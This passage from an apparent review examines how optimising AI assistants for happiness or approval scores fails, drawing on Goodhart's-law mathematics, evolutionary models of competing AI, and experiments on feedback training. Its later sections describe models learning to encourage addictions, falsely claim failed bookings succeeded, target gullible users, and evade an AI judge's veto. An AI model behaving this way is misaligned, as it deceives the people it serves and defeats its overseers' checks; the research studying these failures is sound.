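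For power-law errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the score and target have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is severe, since a happiness survey that correlated 0.9 with actual happiness would be remarkably good by ordinary standards. The limit doesn't apply when the target's tail is heavier than the error's. In that case, an extraordinary score usually belongs to an extraordinarily good assistant, and the score becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

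*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) names the possible outcomes. If the score stays informative among the top scorers and the target rises to its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. In the benign case, the correlation among them fades to zero but the target still rises to its maximum, as happens with normally distributed variables. In the weak case, the target stays below some level short of its maximum, however strict the selection. In the strong case, the target falls to its minimum.

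El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" and "weak" slightly differently, calling a case strong when the correlation among top scorers turns negative. Their power-law example is strong by that definition but weak by the later one, because the target only falls back to its average.

It is hard to know which case applies to real measures. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. For example, when one of the models scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the scores were approximately normal. Answers on a scale from 0 to 10 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, since no answer can be wrong by more than 10. Measures with no natural upper limit, such as hours of use, leave more room for very large errors.

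But the winner can be worse than a random pick even when the error has a light tail. This can happen in the contest with ten tricksters, where the error is a mixture of two bell curves and so has a light tail. The theorems about light tails describe a limit, and a contest of 1,000 may be far from it.

### When the error depends on the target

The reassuring results also assume that an assistant's error is independent of how much good it does. That assumption is doubtful when the error comes from gaming. An assistant that spends the conversation flattering its user has less time to help, so the assistants that gain most from flattery may do the least good.

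For normal variables, the shrinkage formula is easy to extend. Let *c* be the covariance between T and E, which is negative if assistants with larger errors do less good. The expected T of an assistant with score *s* is then

*s* × (Var(T) + *c*) / (Var(T) + Var(E) + 2*c*).

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the corresponding result for very strict selection. They conclude that when both distributions are normal, the target still rises even if the target and the error are dependent. But they assume that the target varies more than the error, which ensures that the factor multiplying *s* is positive. If the error varies more, the factor can be negative.

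Suppose Var(T) is 1, Var(E) is 4 and *c* is −1.5. The factor is −0.5 / 2, or −0.25. Scores again have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the winner among 1,000 assistants again scores about 4.6, so a developer who saw only the scores could not tell this contest from the one without tricks. But the winner's T now averages −1.1 instead of 2.3.

Kwa and colleagues describe another way for dependence to defeat selection. Suppose the target is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Assistants whose T lies between −1 and 1 have noisy scores, with errors of standard deviation 2, and all others have perfectly accurate scores. The errors average zero at every level of T and have light tails. Yet nearly all the very high scores belong to assistants in the noisy middle group, whose T cannot exceed 1, so selection stalls. (They give 0 as the limit of the winners' average T, but it should be 1, because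 within the middle group high scores still favour those near the top.)

With heavy tails, the result can be much worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's main example, T cannot fall below zero, and the smaller an assistant's T, the larger its error tends to be. As selection becomes stricter, the winners' T falls towards zero, which is the strong case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which T has no lower limit and the error has the heaviest tails for the worst options. The winners' T then falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of T. In both examples, the options that do the least good are the most likely to have an enormous error, so strict selection favours them.

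El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated how such an error might arise between a recommendation system and its user. The system shows one item at a time, and the user is more satisfied the closer the item is to what they currently want. The user's current preferences combine their own lasting taste with the influence of items they have already seen, so the system gradually changes the preferences it is meant to satisfy. They generated 100,000 systems that differed only in how strongly they reacted to the user's feedback. They calculated each system's satisfaction score twice, once with the user's true susceptibility to the items shown and once with an estimate that made the user's own taste ten times as influential as it really was.

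The estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. But the system with the highest estimated score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best available system had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation, which involves a single artificial user, as suggestive rather than compelling. It does show that the system with the highest estimated score can have a very low true score even when the two scores correlate well across all the candidates.

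*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues from results like these that developers should treat the strong case as a plausible default, because the conditions for a good outcome are narrow and nobody can find the point at which optimisation turns harmful before reaching it. The second claim is a good reason for caution, since the scores alone may look the same in a safe contest and a harmful one. But it gives no estimate of how often the strong case occurs, and the known examples depend on particular combinations of tails and dependence.

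### What the score leaves out

Even without luck or false answers, a score can mislead if it omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine that maximises a score based on only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so the machine can't increase all of them indefinitely. Each feature also has a lowest possible value.

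Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose the machine stopped with some omitted feature above its minimum. It could reduce that feature slightly without affecting the score, then spend the freed resources on a feature that does count, which would raise the score. So the machine would not yet have reached the highest score.

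One of their examples is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they score only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If none can go below zero, the best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. The highest-scoring state has revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

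An omitted feature can end at its minimum without much harm if it hardly matters. The second theorem therefore gives a condition under which maximising the score becomes arbitrarily harmful. The condition, which the philosopher Sven Neth calls Compactness, is that for any level of overall value, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either infeasible or worse than that level. According to the theorem, Compactness holds exactly when maximising any incomplete score would eventually push overall value below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough.

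Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition does not identify when maximising a score actually makes things worse. He illustrates the problem with a world in which only happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, matter. Their total value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state has happiness and beauty both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose that beauty is hard to measure and a machine maximises happiness alone. It ends with happiness near 4.25 and beauty near 0, for a total of about 4.25.

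Compared with a start at (3, 3), which totals 6, this is a clear loss. The machine may do some good at first, because it can use idle resources to raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, bringing the total to 6.58. After that, it can raise happiness only by giving up beauty. The total is back to 6 at (4, 2), and the trades keep getting worse, until giving up the last unit of beauty raises happiness by only about 0.08.

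If the starting point is (2, 2), with a total of 4, the same final state is a small improvement. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one start ends in a loss and the other in a gain. It is too weak to guarantee harm, because the theorem also requires that beauty can fall low enough, and here beauty cannot fall below zero.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. Suppose value still rises with *x* + *y* but can never fall below zero. Compactness then fails, but the best state is the same, and a machine that maximises happiness still ends up at (4.25, 0).

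He proposes two other conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. It holds in the example because the best state contains a good deal of beauty. Together with the first theorem, it implies that a machine maximising the score will not reach the best state.

Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. It holds if the present state is (3, 3), since no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). When it holds, maximising the score must eventually leave people worse off than they were.

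The difference between the two conditions matters for judging a contest because Minimal Balance shows only that something better was possible. In the example, maximising happiness gives a result 2.39 below the best state, whatever the start. Measuring beauty as well would be worthwhile if doing so reduced value by less than 2.39. Compared with the present, the result is 1.75 worse from the better start and 0.25 better from the worse one. An assistant that maximises a crude happiness score might therefore benefit someone whose life is going badly in most respects, but harm someone who already has a good balance of friends, health and enjoyable work.

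The first theorem also covers some scores that measure none of the things people care about. Neth gives the case in which only *x* matters and the score depends only on *y*. If *y* is a survey answer and *x* is actual happiness, the theorem applies whenever raising survey answers and raising happiness compete for the same resources. A machine that kept maximising survey answers would eventually devote no resources to happiness, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

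These results concern a machine that reaches the highest possible score. As Neth points out, they don't show how long this takes, and the model has no uncertainty and no competitors. A contest among existing assistants may stop well short of the maximum, at a point like (3.58, 3), where both the score and the total have risen. Neth's possible remedies include stopping once things get worse, which requires some way to detect that they have.

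### When gaming wins

In a single contest, the best trickster wins if its trick adds more points than the best honest assistant would otherwise lead by. With 1,000 assistants, ten tricksters and both standard deviations at 1, that lead averages 2.4 points. A trickster nearly always wins with a trick that adds 5 points, but usually loses with one that adds 1.

The lead depends on how much the assistants differ in the good they do and on how many compete. If they differed three times as much, the lead would be 5.4, and the 5-point trick would win slightly less than half the time. The lead shrinks as more assistants compete, if the proportion of tricksters stays the same. With a million assistants it is only 1.4, so a smaller trick is enough.

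Surveying more users reduces the role of luck, which improves the winner's T with or without tricks. But it doesn't correct biased answers, and it makes a trick slightly more likely to decide the contest. If the larger sample halves the standard deviation of the error, the honest assistant's lead falls from 2.4 to 1.9, because the best honest score includes less good luck.

The winning trick leaves people worse off than a random choice only if it does enough harm. In the contest of 1,000, the best trickster has a T of about 1.1 before any harm from the trick, so if the trick lowers T by less than this, the winner still benefits people more than average.

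An assistant can get the highest score without any trick by neglecting things the happiness measure leaves out, but only if those things compete with the measured ones for the assistant's effort or the user's time. It gains almost nothing by not reminding someone to see a doctor if the reminder takes a few seconds and doesn't affect their mood. But if the reminder means an uncomfortable conversation just before the happiness survey, an assistant that avoids the subject will score higher.

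## Models of repeated competition

If a developer keeps copying the high-scoring systems and rerunning the contest, a trick for gaming the happiness measure can spread to most systems even if it raises scores too little to decide a single contest. The small advantage is consistent, so it accumulates over many rounds as the effects of luck average out.

### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose there are only two types of assistant. Helpers raise their scores only by making people happier, while gamers also use a trick. After each round the developer makes more copies of the type that scored higher, and copies behave like the originals. Let *x* be the gamers' share of all assistants. If each type multiplies at a rate equal to its score, *x* changes at the rate

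*x*(1 − *x*) × (gamers' score − helpers' score).

This is the replicator equation, a standard model in biology and economics of how competing types spread. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes change slow while either type is rare, and the difference in scores determines which type gains.

The two types can be systems X and Y from the first section. X, the helper, scores an accurate 7.2. Y, the gamer, scores 7.3, although its users' happiness is only 7.0. Y's lead of 0.1 makes the number of gamers per helper grow by about 10% a round. If gamers start with a 1% share, the contest develops as follows.

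| Round | Gamers' share | Average score | Average happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| 23 | 9% | 7.21 | 7.18 |
| 46 | 50% | 7.25 | 7.10 |
| 69 | 91% | 7.29 | 7.02 |
| 92 | 99% | 7.30 | 7.00 |

A developer who looks only at scores sees slow, steady progress, while people are becoming less happy.

An honest assistant good enough to score 7.5 would displace both types. But if the developer also varies the copies, one of the honest assistant's descendants may start giving compliments before the question, as Y does. That descendant would score up to 7.8 and displace its honest relatives.

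Growth also depends on cost. Suppose each type of assistant earns money in proportion to its score and spends it all on running more copies, so that its growth depends on its score per dollar. A careful assistant that scores 7.5 and costs $1.00 per user gets 7.5 points per dollar. An assistant that games the measure, scoring 7.3 at $0.90 per user, gets 8.1. Happiness affects growth only through score and cost, so the gaming assistant would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 59 rounds even if it did far less good.

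In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) saw a similar result among language-model agents doing arithmetic. When the market charged agents for the length of their output but not for mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds.

### Prizes for the top place

The replicator equation assumes that a slightly better score brings slightly more copies. Many contests instead give everything to the winner, which rewards risk. Suppose 99 assistants have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a hundredth assistant has the same average but a standard deviation of 2. The hundredth assistant comes first about 11% of the time, compared with 1% if all 100 were equally likely to win. If its average were one point lower, it would still win about 4% of the time.

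Copying in proportion to results has the opposite effect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model in which a type's long-run success depends on the average logarithm of its growth. If all copies of a type have good and bad rounds together, large swings hurt it. Suppose good and bad rounds are equally likely, and a type grows by 50% in a good round and shrinks by 40% in a bad one. It gains 5% per round on average, but one round of each leaves it with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of its original number, so it eventually dies out.

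The people who run the competitors may care about more than winning. Economists use "multitasking" models to study how someone weighs a goal they believe in against a proxy that competition rewards. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, combines such a model with cultural evolution, in which competitors copy the practices of those who succeed. Copying alone would eventually make every practice serve only the proxy. In his simulations, competitors' commitment to the goal holds this back, but competitive pressure limits how far they can act on that commitment. He calls the result "lock-in" and suggests it explains why scientists keep pursuing publications in prestigious journals although many think the system rewards the wrong things.

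Gaming can spread even if no competitor intends it. Braganza cites a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which laboratories that publish more train more of the next generation of scientists. Careless methods produce more papers, so they spread, even though no scientist in the model changes methods in response to incentives. Flattery could spread in the same way among AI companies that copy one another's most popular assistants.

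### Wild and domesticated AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition will favour AI systems with traits that harm people. One of his two main premises is that natural selection will act on AI, because a competitive market supplies all it needs, namely variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. The other is that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners who can repay each other, and Hendrycks doubts that these would protect people from AI systems far more capable than humans. He concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, and he expects companies to hand them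 more and more decisions to keep up with rivals.

One trait on his list bears directly on happiness scores. Being useful helps a system spread, but so does merely appearing useful.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many offspring they have, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. In the wild, nobody chooses which animals breed, and those that look after themselves leave the most descendants. The outcome therefore depends on who controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models.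 Boudry and Friederich therefore regard today's systems as domesticated.

They accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. Selection could then well favour systems that seek power and resist being switched off. They also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and could do the same with military AI.

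This reply gives reason to think a drive for dominance is less likely, but little reason to think the same of gaming, because breeders can select only for what they notice. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", and a happiness score is one of these. A developer who breeds assistants for high scores fully controls their reproduction but still ends up with assistants that game the score. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich about dominance, but argues that people are selecting AI to be submissive or sycophantic. On that view, the danger is that an agreeable assistant confirms people in unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions.

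### Machines that make copies of themselves

Economists can generally expect markets to discourage bad products because buyers pay less for them. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether this still works when AI helps produce more AI. In their model, a firm buys a machine and supplies it with electricity. The machine's software divides the output between consumer goods and new machines that carry the same software. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. Occasionally, an error in copying the software creates a machine that makes slightly more than one copy and correspondingly fewer goods.

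What happens next depends on how well buyers can tell machines apart:

- **Buyers can read the software perfectly.** Each kind of machine has its own price, and the price of one that makes too many copies can fall to zero. Its owner would be spending electricity on worthless copies, so supplies less of it. The machine then makes no more copies than an efficient one, and the efficient economy can survive.
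- **Buyers can't tell machines apart.** All machines have the same price and receive the same electricity, so those that make extra copies multiply faster. The only stable outcome is an economy that makes nothing but machines and leaves people with no consumer goods at all.
- **Buyers see a noisy signal of how many copies a machine made.** The only stable outcome is again an economy of machines alone, however small the noise.

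The last result is surprising because even a very accurate signal can let some distortion spread. Suppose the signal can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and its errors follow a triangular distribution, so large errors are rarer than small ones. Suppose also that buyers destroy all the copies from any machine that shows more than 1.1 copies, which an efficient machine never does. A machine that makes 1.03 copies gets caught 4.5% of the time. On average 1.03 × 0.955 = 0.98 of its copies survive, so it dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gets caught only 0.5% of the time, and 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 copies survive, so it spreads. As the distortion shrinks, the risk of being caught shrinks faster than the advantage, so a small enough distortion always spreads.

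This result is less alarming than it looks for two reasons. First, it depends on the shape of the noise. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous distribution, so errors close to the maximum are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine making 1.01 copies would get caught 5% of the time and would die out. Second, stability doesn't imply that the distorted machines spread quickly. At a growth rate of 0.5% per generation, they would take about 930 generations to go from 1% of the population to half. Buyers who could follow a line of machines for that long would notice that it averaged 1.01 copies, but in the model they see only one signal for each machine.

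Today's assistants do not build their own successors. Ely and Szentes present the self-copying machine as a simplified picture of AI that helps to promote AI. In a happiness contest, putting effort into the score instead of the user corresponds to making extra copies. The model implies that a rough check removes blatant gaming, such as deleting every low answer, but lets slight gaming, such as asking for a rating when the user is cheerful, spread.

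### People choosing which AI to use

An assistant can also serve its own user well while harming everybody else. *Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2022) simulates this with 500 individuals who repeatedly meet in pairs. At each meeting, both choose one of four actions, and a random table of payoffs determines what each gains or loses. Individuals without AI see an imprecise version of the table, while those who have bought AI let it choose for them using the true table. Individuals tend to copy those who have done better, and can buy AI if they have enough to afford it.

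The simulation offers four kinds of AI. The "selfish" kind predicts what an opponent without AI will do and takes the most it can for its owner. The "utilitarian" kind maximises the two players' combined payoff. A third kind plays as people do, but with perfect information. The "Human Conscious" kind tries to ensure that people without AI do no worse on average than they would against another person.

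At the start, 90% of the population has no AI and the rest have one of the four kinds. By the end, 54% have selfish AI. The other 46% have none and can no longer afford it, because early buyers gained so much at their expense. Owners of selfish AI average 370 points, and people without AI average −104. In a world without AI, the average would be 149.

If everyone had utilitarian AI, the average would be 378 points, more than the owners of selfish AI get. But nobody has a reason to keep it, because a utilitarian AI will sacrifice its owner's payoff whenever others gain more. In the simulation, people always abandon it, even when no other kind of AI is available. The advantage of selfish AI depends on having people to exploit. When it is the only kind available, its owners average 510 points if a quarter of the population has it, but 150 if everyone does.

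Fernandes and colleagues also simulated free AI, and selfish AI spread to 89% of the population. With few people left to exploit, inequality was low and average wealth was about the same as in a world without AI. When Human Conscious AI was the only kind available, about 40% of people adopted it. Its owners averaged 168 points and everyone else 172, so both groups did better than they would without AI. They conclude that regulation would have to require this kind of AI, since people choose the selfish kind when they can. They also suggest that people could refuse to deal with owners of selfish AI, which would make a good reputation valuable, but they did not simulate this.

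The payoffs are abstract points, and the simulation assumes that each AI understands its owner's interests perfectly. Measuring each user's own happiness perfectly would therefore not change the result, because the harm falls on other people. For example, an assistant that helps its user win every family argument might get excellent ratings while making the rest of the family miserable.

### When competition helps

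Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Boudry and Friederich describe how airlines compete on their safety records and investigate every accident, because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Regulators and a better understanding of the physics also helped, but the market worked because a crash, unlike a slow decline in a user's friendships, is public, unmistakable and easy to blame on a particular company.

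Lo and Zhao's model shows how much depends on giving credit to the right system. In it, an AI system can spend a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people. People reward a helpful system with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, and the reward is a fraction *B* of what a system normally earns. Selection favours systems that always help if

(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*.

Suppose helping uses 10% of a system's resources. If people always recognise help, a reward of 10% is enough. If they are right three times in four, the reward must be 20%. If they can only guess, no reward is large enough, however much good the helpful systems do. When help makes people richer and able to spend more on AI, unhelpful systems gain as much as helpful ones.

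Lo and Zhao find that when evaluators make mistakes, genuinely helpful systems win only if the penalty for failing an evaluation is moderate. A weak penalty doesn't deter unhelpful systems, while a very strong one can favour systems that merely look helpful or evade the evaluation.

Users can also protect themselves by leaving. In the contest between X and Y, the gamer loses its lead if about a tenth of its users leave each round after noticing the trick. They have to notice early, though, because if the harm takes 50 rounds to show, gamers already make up about 60% of the assistants by then. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who notice flattery stop chatting with the AI and use it only for practical tasks. But one user described coming to accept the flattery out of loneliness, so the users it affects most may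 be the least likely to leave.

A choice of providers can help users even if no provider shares their interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that competition between several AI systems, each with its own goals, can serve a user who consults them about as well as a perfectly aligned system would, provided that some weighted average of the systems' goals is close to the user's own. For example, if one assistant reassures too much and another criticises too much, the goals of a user who wants an honest opinion lie between theirs. The condition becomes easier to meet as more varied systems enter the market. In tests on film recommendations and ethical judgements, giving a language model slightly different instructions soon produced enough variety, although no single version matched the user well.

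Competition on a single happiness score tends to reduce that variety in providers' goals. If every provider learns that flattery raises ratings, all of them err in the same direction, and no average of their goals comes close to what the user wants. A related paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), covers markets with many users. Its stronger condition is that each provider's interests are roughly a weighted sum of its users' interests, with no negative weights. A company comes close to meeting this condition if it earns more when its users are better off, but not if it earns more when they are lonely.

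Even users who can judge assistants well may not bother, because checking whether an assistant really helps takes time. If enough people check, the resulting pressure improves assistants for everyone, including those who never check. Lo and Zhao show that when the benefits are shared equally, careful evaluators gradually disappear, and so does the incentive to help. Careful checking can survive when evaluators also gain something for themselves, but only if enough people check at the start.

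## Experiments that reward models for approval

The contests in the last two sections were mostly hypothetical, but since 2024 researchers have run real ones, in which training favours whichever replies earn a language model the most approval. Most use simulated users, which are other language models that play people and give ratings. These experiments can show whether models start to game a score when training rewards them for it, but not whether people end up happier or unhappier, because none of them measures happiness.

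### Training on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show directly that training a model on users' ratings can teach it to manipulate and deceive those users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all their tests.

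In each round of training, the model held many conversations, and a simulated user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then adjusted the model to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the disapproved ones. They repeated this process, starting each round with the newly adjusted model, until the ratings stopped rising.

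The experiments used four settings. In the therapy setting, simulated users described a problem such as drinking or gambling and wanted to hear that they could carry on. The model learned to encourage them. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model called this plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

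In the booking setting, the model tried to book something for the user, such as a flight or a table, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if it hadn't tried yet, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In the advice setting, users were undecided about something risky, such as trying online gambling. The simulation gave users who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In the politics setting, the model was sycophantic from the start and learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme opinions.

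The false booking report is measurement manipulation, because it raises the rating by deceiving the person who gives it. The encouragement in the therapy setting gets high ratings because users rate the reply before any consequences appear.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although under this training method new tactics could arise only through random variation in the model's replies. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma 2. The largest had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion.

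### Gaming a small minority of users

Many people who ask a therapist about their drinking would rate honest advice above encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice and a few rewarded encouragement. The model saw background notes about each user, which described those who rewarded encouragement as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

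Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also tell the two types apart without the word "gullible". In one variation, with equal numbers of both types, the notes differed only in hints about the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit users who liked red. In another, the model started with identical information about both types and had to work out a user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

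This tactic would barely change an assistant's average score. If encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating from 4 to 9, and 2% of users are susceptible, the average rises by only 0.1. Luck could easily hide such a small lead in a single contest between whole assistants, although a lead of 0.1 was enough for the gaming assistant to take over in the earlier example of repeated copying. Training can pick up the tactic much faster because it compares individual conversations. A high rating from a susceptible user can put a conversation in the top sixteenth, however rare such users are.

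Standard tests also failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The second checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. Scores often stayed about the same even when every user in training was susceptible. When only 2% were, the scores did not differ from the original model's. None of these tests includes a gullible user who wants permission to gamble, so the harmful behaviour had little chance to appear.

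The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. The researchers note that such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually arrives at its reply, but the result is a reason not to judge an assistant by the concern for happiness it expresses.

### Added safety training and filtering

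As the first of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's results on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The other remedy was a filter in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and vetoed the harmful ones, so a harmful reply could not count as a success however much the user liked it. The researchers tried several versions, including one that gave GPT-4o-mini a list of principles and one that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

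In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which also avoided a bad rating and was harder for the judge to recognise. The researchers had told the judge that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this had little effect.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge did remove most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were borderline at worst. Yet training on them taught the AI to produce plainly harmful replies. In Ely and Szentes's model, a rough check lets slight distortions spread, but in this experiment slight distortions in the training data led to blatant ones in the AI's behaviour.

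### How realistic the simulated users are

Parts of the simulation are artificial. Real booking tools usually work, and people who start gambling don't always have a good time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. Their simulated users also rated every reply, whereas a company gets ratings only from users who choose to give them.

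The main defence of these experiments is the result with 2% of users. If a model can find and exploit a small minority, it doesn't matter that most people would never reward such behaviour. Some people plausibly would, because they like having their views confirmed or because they give their rating before the harm shows. The booking setting doesn't require unusual users, since nobody can penalise an error they can't see.

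Simulated users may still be too easy to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared AI models' conversations with real people to their conversations with another model playing the person. Real people were less sycophantic than the AI they were talking to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the AI. Simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had a reply to respond to, whereas real people became only slightly sycophantic. This suggests that experiments with simulated users could exaggerate how readily flattery wins approval. But *PRISM-X* measured how users wrote, not how they rated replies, so the size of any exaggeration is unknown.

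There is some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught models to convince paid evaluators that wrong answers were right. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test with a chatbot's users, who could leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get one, and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. They compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts. The more weight the predictions had in a version's training reward, the more Love reactions it received. The version trained with the most weight on the predictions also began to end conversations unnecessarily, possibly because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye.

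That is a much milder form of gaming than encouraging an addict, but it shows that a chatbot can learn a pointless habit from real users' approval. The approval rate alone would not reveal this habit, which the researchers noticed by reading the replies.

### Two messages competing for one audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for customers, voters and readers. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but to stay true to the source.

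For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people, many of them apparently film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each person commented on both messages and chose one. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

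El and Zou then compared the trained models with the untrained ones, using products, candidates and articles not used in training. A trained model that was no better than its untrained version would win 50% of the time. The trained Llama won about 56% of the time on sales pitches, and the trained Qwen won 55–58% on social media posts. Qwen hardly improved on sales pitches, winning 50.1% with the simpler training method and 50.5% with the other.

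Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on preferred messages | Trained on comments too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
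| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The rates rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, but most increases were small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% with the simpler method, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The three runs behind each figure repeated only GPT-4o's check, so they don't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the model again.

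The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it is, because it sometimes pairs a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, both from Llama but from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

Within a single model, win rates and dishonesty did not always rise together. Llama's trained social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but won barely more often. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, but only 13 of the 20 problem rates rose. Misrepresentation and populist language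 increased with both audiences. Changes in the other three problems depended on the audience, and with the second audience, encouragement of unsafe acts became slightly less common on average.

The labels also cover different kinds of behaviour. "Disinformation" here means adding a number that the source doesn't contain, such as a death toll of 80 when the article reported at least 78. "Populist" refers to phrases like "take back", which may be unwelcome but aren't necessarily false.

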